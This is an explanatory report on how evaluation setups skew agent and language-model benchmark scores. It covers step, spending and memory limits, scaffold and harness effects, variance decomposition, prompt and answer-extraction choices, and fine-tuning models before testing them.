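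*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) shows that the same step limit can affect models very differently. Its agents have 20 steps to resolve contradictory reports from other agents, in tasks that take about 10. Claude Opus 5 almost never reaches the limit but passes only 25 percent of the tasks, so its failures have other causes. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash reaches the limit in 89 percent of runs and passes 3 percent. At low effort, it takes fewer steps, reaches the limit in 39 percent of runs and passes 13.5 percent. Testing it only at high effort would badly underestimate its capability. More steps alone might not help much, since it was found to repeat the same searches.

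GPT-6 Astra leads that benchmark with 28.7 percent, but its median run took 27 steps, so it must have had a higher step limit than the other 14 models. Part of its 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 may come from the extra steps.

An action limit hides a skill when it stops runs that are still making progress, or when even a perfect player who starts without the hidden information would often run out of actions. Evaluators can check for the second problem by calculating how often such a player would succeed within the limit, which *DetourBench* leaves to future work. In the invented task with the lookalike records, this player would succeed 59 percent of the time. A model that scores 59 percent there has chosen as well as the available information allows, even though it fails about two tasks in five.

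## Coding agents: scaffolds, spending caps and machine limits

A coding agent can run out of money, time or memory, or reach a limit on the number of actions it may take. These limits come from the evaluator's budget and machines, and the scaffold affects how fast the agent reaches them. Some studies find that changing the scaffold changes a model's score by 15 points or more, while others find almost no effect.

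### Spending and time limits

A cap on spending gives expensive models fewer tokens than cheap ones. AlgoTune, a 2025 benchmark in which models try to make numerical programs run faster, set a cap of $1 per task. Suppose a task takes 300,000 tokens. A model that costs $1 per million tokens finishes it for 30 cents. A model that costs $5 per million would need $1.50, so it reaches the cap two-thirds of the way through. If many tasks are like this, the cheaper model can rank higher even if the expensive one is more capable.

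The scaffold also affects how soon a spending cap stops a run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models under three scaffolds: Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On one test set, 45 hard tasks from a collection of real software repairs called SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.3-Flash cost about 1.95 yuan per attempt under Claude Code and 0.54 yuan under OpenCode. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts under Claude Code and 36 of 90 under OpenCode, a difference that could easily be chance. With a cap of 1 yuan per attempt, the model would probably have looked much worse under Claude Code.

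Part of the extra cost comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that a scaffold sends with every step. These take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash still used the most tokens under mini-SWE-agent, because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 under Claude Code, and each step sends the whole history again.

Time limits can lower scores less than the number of timeouts suggests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) introduced a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks and gave each attempt 50 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash hit this limit 78 times, but 65 of those attempts still passed because the evaluators graded whatever code the agent had written by then. If the other 13 had also passed with more time, Gemini's score would have risen from 94.9 to 96.9 percent, level with GPT-6 Astra. Those 13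 attempts can't fully explain the gap on the 51 hardest tasks, where Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30.

### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 lists the recommended memory and processing power for each of its command-line tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows that scores also depend on how strictly the evaluator enforces these amounts. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine. The software that manages containers has one setting for the memory it reserves for a container and another for the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. As many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The official leaderboard uses a hosting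 service that lets containers exceed the recommended amount briefly.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. Three of them show the pattern:

| Limit on resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
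| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but barely improved the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced infrastructure errors by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had succeeded, those attempts would explain only 1.6 points of the increase. Unless the rest is chance, it comes from solutions that need a lot of memory, such as those that install large packages or run heavy test suites.

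In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some language models start by installing the usual data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others implement the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A tight limit therefore favors code that uses little memory, and raising it lets heavier methods succeed too.

The experiment leaves open whether memory limits change the ranking of models from different companies, because Anthropic saw the effect in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested others. The effect depends on the tasks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

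Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved amount and the kill point separately, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. It also advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match. That threshold is too low if one evaluator enforces the limits strictly and another has none, since scores under those two conditions differed by 6 points.

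Machine limits can also interfere with grading. In the original SWE-bench Pro, the test software sometimes started up to 128 parallel processes on small files and crashed without running any tests. Dan and colleagues capped the number of processes at four.

### Large and small scaffold effects

The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* by Zhang and colleagues collects examples of scaffolds having large effects on scores. xAI's Grok 4 solved 58.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified under the academic scaffold SWE-agent and 72 to 75 percent under xAI's own scaffold. On a 50-task version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent under SWE-agent and 34 percent under a general-purpose scaffold.

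The score gaps between scaffolds are too large to be chance. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 6 points. But different teams built the scaffolds with different amounts of effort, so it's hard to say what caused the gaps. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one, a gap that mostly reflects how well someone connected the scaffold.

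Dan and colleagues found much smaller effects when they ran three open models under three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. Pi, the only one not yet introduced, is a small open-source scaffold. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

One paper reports that the task explains 32 percent of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7 percent and the scaffold 0.3 percent. Yet switching scaffolds changes Inkling's score by 7.5 points.

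### How an average can hide a pairing

An invented example with two models and two scaffolds shows how both can be true. The numbers are percentages of tasks solved:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Variance decomposition writes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

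The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall average, the model effect and the scaffold effect. For model A under scaffold X, these terms give 70 = 60 + 5 + 0 + 5, with the interaction last. The variance is the average squared distance from the overall average, here (10² + 0² + 10² + 0²)/4 = 50. The model effects contribute 25 of this, the interactions 25 and the scaffold effects nothing. Moving from X to Y still lowers model A's score by ten points and raises model B's by ten, but these changes cancel out in the average.

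The published shares of variance are smaller still because they refer to single attempts, which either pass or fail. At a 60 percent success rate, the variance of a single outcome is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 2,400 in squared percentage points. The interactions in the example account for 25 of those 2,400, about 1 percent, even though they represent ten-point changes.

The same conversion works for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The average success rate in its table is about 94 percent, which gives a variance of about 570. The scaffold accounts for 0.29 percent of this, or 1.7, and the square root is 1.3, so a scaffold typically raises or lowers the score by 1.3 points. The same calculation gives 3.9 points for the model. The model's typical effect is therefore about three times the scaffold's, although its share of the variance is about nine times as large. Most of the remaining variance, 65 percent of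 the total, comes from differences between single attempts that the model, scaffold and task don't explain.

Two of the three models were also close to a perfect score, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise their results. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 41 under Pi and 45 under each of the other two scaffolds. Inkling solved 21 under Pi and 32 under OpenCode, a difference of 22 percentage points. The measured effect of the scaffold would probably be larger on a harder benchmark.

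Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result in their own experiment. They tested three models under three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But they had chosen models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, and they had deliberately left retries and error recovery out of their simplest scaffold. Adding a much weaker model or dropping the simplest scaffold would have lowered the ratio.

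They also count six cases in which two models swap places when the scaffold changes. Three of these depend on a difference of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts. Variance shares depend on the models and scaffolds tested, so neither the 0.3 percent nor the 7.8 percent figure applies to coding agents in general.

### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

Liu and Han compare each change of scaffold with a plain rerun of the same setup. Two runs of the same model typically disagreed on 13 percent of the 45 hard tasks, whether or not the scaffold changed. Two runs with different models disagreed on 26 percent. Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold was detectably better than another. Even Claude Opus 5.5 did no better with Claude Code, its maker's own product. It solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

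The 45 tasks are too few to rule out moderate effects, because a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. With a set of 445 easier tasks, a true difference of about 5 points would be significant four times in five. Eight of the 12 comparisons on that set, each between two scaffolds for the same model, ruled out differences larger than 5 points.

Liu and Han found two large effects, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When Claude Code cut off a long reply, it asked the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Cut-off replies ended 34 OpenCode attempts, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase fits this explanation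 but isn't statistically conclusive.

OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks when both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. OpenCode solved 27 tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Their scores on the larger set differed by less than 2 points. A company choosing a scaffold for one of these models would learn little from results for the other.

The large effects with a known cause come from specific obstacles for a model, such as an unfinished reply or a poor connection to the test. Mature scaffolds have mostly removed these obstacles for popular models, which may be why scores differ so little between those scaffolds. But a new model can still run into an obstacle that no earlier model met, so small average differences don't guarantee that a scaffold is safe to use for every model.

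### Whether better models need less scaffolding

If a scaffold mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its benefit should shrink as models improve. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested this by comparing scaffolds with the model held fixed. They first took results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The table shows how many points three more elaborate scaffolds gained over mini-SWE-agent. The share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that this gain represents is in brackets:

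| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 9.6 (20%) | 4.1 (12%) | – |
| OpenHands | 13.6 (29%) | 5.5 (16%) | – |
| "Tools" | 10.4 (22%) | 7.5 (21%) | 5.6 (17%) |

All three gains shrink, partly because a stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix. The shares, which account for this, fall by almost half for SWE-agent and OpenHands but only slightly for the entry labelled "Tools".

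Hu and colleagues ran ten open models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families under mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. This difference is about ten tasks, and a rerun could easily produce a change of that size. With DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest model, larger for those in the middle and 0.6 points for the strongest.

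The strongest models gained the most from scaffolding on longer, more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing software by studying how the original behaves, OpenCode consistently helped only the latest models. On the full set of 200 tasks, it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5 percent.

To find the source of these gains, Hu and colleagues added one feature at a time to mini-SWE-agent. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Helper agents for studying the original program, comparing outputs and checking the final code added 5.9 points for Qwen and 4.5 for DeepSeek. These helpers were closely tailored to ProgramBench, so their gains may not carry over to other tasks. General-purpose helper agents lowered the scores.

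Compaction cut the number of tokens the models read by 54 and 77 percent but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Hu and colleagues think the summaries left out details the agents needed later. The agents also took far fewer steps with compaction, so they may have lost track of unfinished work and stopped too early.

The added features worked partly by improving how agents used their probes, or runs of the original program. In one task, the agent under mini-SWE-agent made 133 probes without covering the program's main functions and passed 25 percent of the tests. With all the added features, it made 43 probes and passed 68 percent. In another task, the agent under mini-SWE-agent started writing after three probes and passed 62 percent. With all the features, it made 45 probes and passed 75 percent. A scaffold can therefore help a capable model use a limited budget well, which is different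 from correcting its mistakes.

### A ladder of small models

Scaffolds might matter most for very small models that run on a home computer. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each attempted 18 tasks that required it to produce files, and a program gave partial credit for the contents. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

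| Parameters | Mingbird | Pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.150 |

Mingbird has the highest average at every model size. Wang and Huang built it for small models on Windows and also created the tasks, so this is a favourable test. Its scores also vary a lot between runs. The smallest model scored 0.664, 0.503 and 0.431 in three runs under the same conditions. Mingbird still led goose in a repeat, by 0.508 to 0.476.

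Whether the table shows a good scaffold helping more or less as model size increases depends on which columns are compared. The gap between the best and worst scaffold grows from 0.65 to 0.82, mainly because mini-SWE-agent stays near the bottom. It ends the run when a model keeps replying in the wrong format, which the Qwen models in the test often did. Mingbird's lead over goose shrinks from 0.508 to 0.250, but with the largest model, both scaffolds scored perfectly on eight of the 18 tasks, so neither could lead on those. On the other ten tasks, Mingbird's lead averages 0.45.

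Leaving out the perfect ties isn't entirely fair either, because it removes tasks where goose did just as well. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also comes from a different family than the other three, which complicates the comparison. Wang and Huang conclude that their data can't show whether the benefit grows or shrinks with model size.

Small models in the experiment often failed by repeating the same mistake until the episode ended. In one task, the smallest model under Pi tried to list a directory 274 times, and 273 of the commands were identical. Each error message made the conversation longer until the context window was full. Under Mingbird, which blocks repeated calls and can clear the conversation, the same model scored 0.786 on this task.

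Removing one of Mingbird's rules against repetition lowered the smallest model's average score by 0.411. On eight tasks, that model produced a required file only when the rule was on. The main idea behind Mingbird's design was a set of final checks on whether the work is complete, but these made no clear difference to the score at any model size.

Some of the other scaffolds' failures came from the operating system. For example, Pi's model kept repeating a command with a Unix-style path, which failed on the Windows test machine. The same error appeared in 11 of Pi's 18 attempts with the smallest model, so Pi's low score is partly due to the computer Wang and Huang used.

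Together with Hu and colleagues' results, this makes a single trend unlikely. A scaffold can get a weak model out of loops or help a strong model organise a long project, but it helps little with short repairs that a strong model already handles well.

### New tasks or more frequent success

A better harness can raise a score by making new tasks solvable or by making success more frequent on tasks the model could already solve sometimes. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separated the two by running each task many times. They compared pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, with pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

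1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a new harness raises a model's success rate on some task from 10 to 50 percent per attempt. With the old harness, the model already had a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, so the new harness has made it more reliable without adding a task to those it can solve. If the old success rate was zero, any success with the new harness would add one.

Kim and colleagues used an automated method that repeatedly rewrites a harness and keeps the version that does best on validation tasks. They first tested the optimised harness on 100 legal cases from LawBench, in which the model has to name the criminal charges. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt success rate by 25 percentage points, but the number of cases solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53 to 56. The model still solved 49 of the original 53 cases, and it solved 7 new ones.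 Those 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points.

With this harness, the 20B model beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points on a single attempt. But the larger model was ahead with 11 or more attempts per case, and with 64 it solved 60 cases.

The counts of gained and lost cases are less certain than they look, because a model that solves a task 1 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of failing all 64 attempts. So some of the seven new cases may have been solvable before, and some of the four lost ones may still be solvable.

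A harness can let a model solve new tasks by giving it access to information it lacked. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question in its second search and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The optimised harness instead searched for the name or title from its first search. It found the article 125 times, and the model answered correctly in 122 attempts.

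Such cases were rare among the hard HotpotQA questions, where the share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 70.7 percent to at most 73.2 percent. The share rose more on the hard tasks of AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, from 82.5 percent to between 88.9 and 92.1 percent, depending on the optimisation run. Raising the model's reasoning effort under the original harness also raised it to 92.1 percent.

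None of this tests repository repair directly, but Liu and Han offer some evidence on it by checking whether a scaffold has tasks that only it can solve. They looked at 12 cases in which, in each of two runs, one scaffold solved a task and the other failed. The same scaffold succeeded both times in five cases, and a different one succeeded each time in seven, which is about what chance would produce. This fits the view that ordinary scaffold changes mostly affect how often a model succeeds. But the test covers only two fairly weak Qwen models, and 12 cases are too few to rule out the possibility that a scaffold lets a model solve a few tasks it otherwise couldn't.

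### Disclosing, fixing or varying the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" listing the machine and its limits, the tools, how the scaffold manages the context, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks results, and which actions it permits. They accept two designs for comparing models. Evaluators can use the same harness for every model, or they can test each model under several harnesses and report how much the scores and rankings change. The second design requires at least two models and two harnesses.

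Disclosure takes little effort and would help readers notice unequal conditions, but it has to be very detailed to be enough. Anthropic's cluster used Terminal-Bench's published memory amounts, but its scores still differed from the leaderboard's because the cluster and the leaderboard enforced those amounts differently. Readers can't work out from even a complete card how many points a difference in setup is worth.

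Running every model in the same harness removes unequal conditions, but the result then depends on which harness the evaluator picked. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Inkling trails GLM-5.3 by 12.5 points when both run under Pi and by 4.8 points when both run under OpenCode.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far agent benchmarks support claims about models. Its reliability measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a ranking would stay the same with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. Across 22 benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (a model with its scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

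Adding tasks hardly helps with the second kind of ranking. With an unlimited number of tasks, reliability approaches

V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / n),

where V_model is the variance between models, V_interaction is the variance from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and n is the number of scaffolds. If both variances are 25, as in the two-by-two example, reliability can't exceed 0.50 with one scaffold. The limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.83 with five. In the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many more tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks would help more when the aim is a general ranking, raising it from about 0.44 to 0.75.

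These estimates are rough because the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues describe in most detail used only two or three scaffolds each. Some were general-purpose scaffolds that performed poorly on coding, so the estimates may overstate the problem for mature coding products.

Testing several harnesses gives the most information, but each one adds to the cost. A locked harness is a reasonable default for a regular leaderboard if the evaluator reruns some models unchanged and tries a few of them under a second harness. Liu and Han recommend reporting such a rerun with every harness difference, because without one evaluators can't distinguish a scaffold effect from ordinary variation. If the second harness changes a model's result by much more than the rerun does, the evaluator should check that model's transcripts for an obstacle such as OpenCode's unfinished replies before publishing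 its rank.

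## Fixed prompts and unequal preparation

Even a question-and-answer test with no tools or long episodes can distort the measured gap in capability between two models. Most such tests use the same prompt for every model, and that prompt may suit one model better than another. One model's training may also have resembled the test more closely.

### A prompt that supplies the strategy

Most models do better on hard questions if they work through the problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models do this unprompted, while others may need an instruction. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured what the instruction is worth. They started from the plain prompts of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, and compared them with prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. These are the scores of four models on 1,000 questions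 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects:

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1% | 75.3% |
| o3-mini | 77.1% | 76.2% |

Llama leads the much smaller Qwen model by 20 points with the plain prompt, but by only 2 with the step-by-step prompt. Gemini's lead over Llama, however, grows from 1 point to 7. The step-by-step instruction does not improve the score of o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the four. The step-by-step prompt also has a different layout, but Qwen scores only 41.7 percent with the new layout alone, so its gain comes from the instruction.

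Aali and colleagues report that rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks when they gave each model the best of five prompts. Some of these changes are within the margin of error. On MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind o3-mini to 2.2 points ahead, and each score is uncertain by about 3 points. Automated methods that search for better instructions and examples barely improved on the step-by-step prompt, raising the average score from 66.2 to 66.3 percent.

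### Answer formats and extractors

Some evaluators don't have the model write an answer, but compare the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D at the start of its reply and count the most likely letter as its choice. Verma tried this on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, after wrapping each question in the markup that chat models use for conversations. Qwen3-14B scored 77.2 percent when it wrote its answers and 21.1 percent under letter scoring, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the model didn't begin its replies with a letter, so the probabilities at that position had little to do with its choice.

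The same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. Mistral-7B scored 51 percent on MMLU in another of Verma's tests, so under letter scoring it would probably beat Qwen3-14B by a wide margin.

When models do write their answers, a program has to find the answer in the text. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 open models on 15 benchmarks and told them to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. They scored the replies with pattern-matching rules, then again with a large language model that judged whether each answer was correct. Its verdicts agreed with those of human graders 97.5 percent of the time. The table shows how many points the pattern-matching rules cost each model:

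| Larger and smaller model | Questions | Larger model loses | Smaller model loses | Change in the larger model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B and 8B | Mathematics | 30.4 | 5.4 | −25.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B and 4B | Multiple choice | 23.8 | 3.2 | −20.6 |
| Llama-3 70B and 3B | Multiple choice | 1.1 | 13.1 | +12.0 |

In mathematics, the rules found no answer in more than 60 percent of Llama-3 70B's replies, though nearly half of those replies were correct. The rules found Qwen-3 32B's multiple-choice answers but didn't recognise them as matching the reference, and the model fell about 18 places among the 36 models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports a similar case on MMLU, where pattern matching ranks Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B and human graders rank it below.

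Such failures matter to a developer whose software has to read the replies, but they don't measure mathematical ability. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead trained a small language model to compare each reply with the reference answer. On the MATH benchmark, this model graded 93.7 percent of the replies correctly, compared with 73.3 percent for the rules.

### GPQA Diamond in four libraries

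Evaluators usually run a benchmark through a software library that comes with its own prompt and settings. One of these settings is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely one. Epoch AI compared how four libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each.

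| Library | Instructions in the prompt | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Think step by step | None | 0.0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Think step by step, then give the letter on the last line | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | Give the letter on the last line | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

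A system message is a general instruction that comes before the question. In simple-evals, reasoning models get no system message, and two older Claude models get a long one.

Epoch AI does not give a separate score for each library. The 74 to 80 percent range it found for the model gpt-oss is about as wide as the variation between repeated runs of a single setup. Epoch AI also found that AI companies' published GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs, and it concludes that the prompt usually matters little when modern reasoning models take simple tests like this one.

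For other models, the choice of library could matter a lot, because only two of the four prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning. In Aali and colleagues' tests on a larger set of 446 GPQA questions, asking for it raised Qwen3 4B's score from 35.2 to 50.0 percent and left o3-mini's at about 66 percent.

Prompts can still change the ranking of recent models on less familiar tasks. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) used six automated methods to improve the prompts of eight models, then tested them on 559 chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 with the original prompts but above both after optimization. The best method varied by model.

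### Worked examples on τ-bench

Evaluators also put worked examples into prompts, and the order of the examples can affect the score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its MMLU score ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 percent.

The creators of ComtradeBench, Zhang and colleagues, looked at how such choices affect the gap between models. They used τ-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent, talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The benchmark comes with four scaffolds:

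- Tool calling uses the model's built-in way of operating software.
- Few-shot adds worked examples to the prompt.
- Act has the model write each action as text.
- ReAct has it write down its reasoning before each action.

Three models attempted the same 15 retail tasks once under each scaffold. The table shows how many they solved:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
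| Tool calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

With the worked examples, Sonnet's lead over Haiku grew from 0.067 to 0.200, or from one task to three, and only because Haiku solved two fewer tasks. The researchers then reran Sonnet with tool calling, without changing anything, and it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, which raised its score from 0.733 to 0.867. If that had been the first result, Sonnet would have led Haiku by three tasks without any examples, and the examples would have appeared not to affect the gap.

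Fifteen tasks can reveal only very large effects. The researchers used a sign test, which uses only the tasks where two results differ. If five tasks differed, all in the same direction, the scores would be 33 points apart, yet chance alone would produce a split that uneven 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. The largest difference for any model in the table is four tasks, between GPT-4o's results with tool calling and with ReAct, and it is far from significant.

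The evidence that ReAct lowers scores here is slightly better, because ReAct came last for all three models. If the scaffolds made no difference, the chance of the same one coming last all three times would be at most 1 in 16.

### Training on the test task

A model can also do better on a test because its developer prepared it for that kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, developers may include question-and-answer exercises in the training data or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark results. This is different from leaking the test questions into the training data. The paper treats these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they make models hard to compare.

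To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models, which are models that haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. They split them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. They then fitted accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K with the formula

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

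Next they fine-tuned every model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. All models got the same data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems to prepare for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher, so the fine-tuning hadn't simply pushed all the models up to the same maximum.

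In a further experiment that supports the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. The lead disappeared when both groups got the fine-tuning.

Part of the newer models' advantage came from the question format. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format, newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats.

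### The same fine-tuning for every model

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, ICLR 2026) turns this correction into a general method. Every model gets the same fine-tuning on a benchmark's training questions before being tested on that benchmark. The paper covers 24 benchmarks and 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

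The researchers ranked the models on each benchmark and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76 percent of model pairs before and 88 percent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The biggest outlier was a question-answering test called NQ-Open, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

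Better agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate, because fine-tuning might erase real differences in what models are good at and leave mainly differences in size and total training. After fine-tuning, a single factor explains 86 percent of the variation in scores, up from 70 percent, and that factor rises with the computing power used in training.

The researchers reply that the ranking existed before fine-tuning. Ranking base models by how well they predict ordinary text before any fine-tuning gives nearly the same order as their benchmark scores afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. This is good evidence for base models, but the average τ is only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use.

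The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look better than it is. The researchers left out six benchmarks that behaved oddly during fine-tuning, for instance because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve.

### Potential and the model as delivered

One objection to train-before-test is that nobody uses the fine-tuned models it scores. Suppose model A scores 70 percent as delivered and 75 after fine-tuning, while model B scores 50 and then 80. A company that plans to fine-tune should choose B, but someone who will use the model as delivered should choose A. For that user, model A's earlier preparation is a real advantage, at least on tasks that resemble the test, and train-before-test cancels it out.

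Zhang and colleagues accept this. They describe their scores as a measure of potential to be used alongside ordinary testing, mainly by developers choosing a model to adapt. They also argue that ordinary scores are less reliable than they look, because two tests of the same skill often rank models differently. Before fine-tuning, the rankings from the two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55.

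The method also leaves out many of the models people most want to compare. Some companies don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models, and none of the 61 models is closed. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies. That may be fair, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to compare closed models.

Even for open models, many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and those that exist may not match the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that the training data for MMLU is mostly reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. On reasoning tasks, different training sets can give the same model very different scores. The paper proposes a reinforcement learning version that needs no training set, but the evaluator must still be able to train the model.

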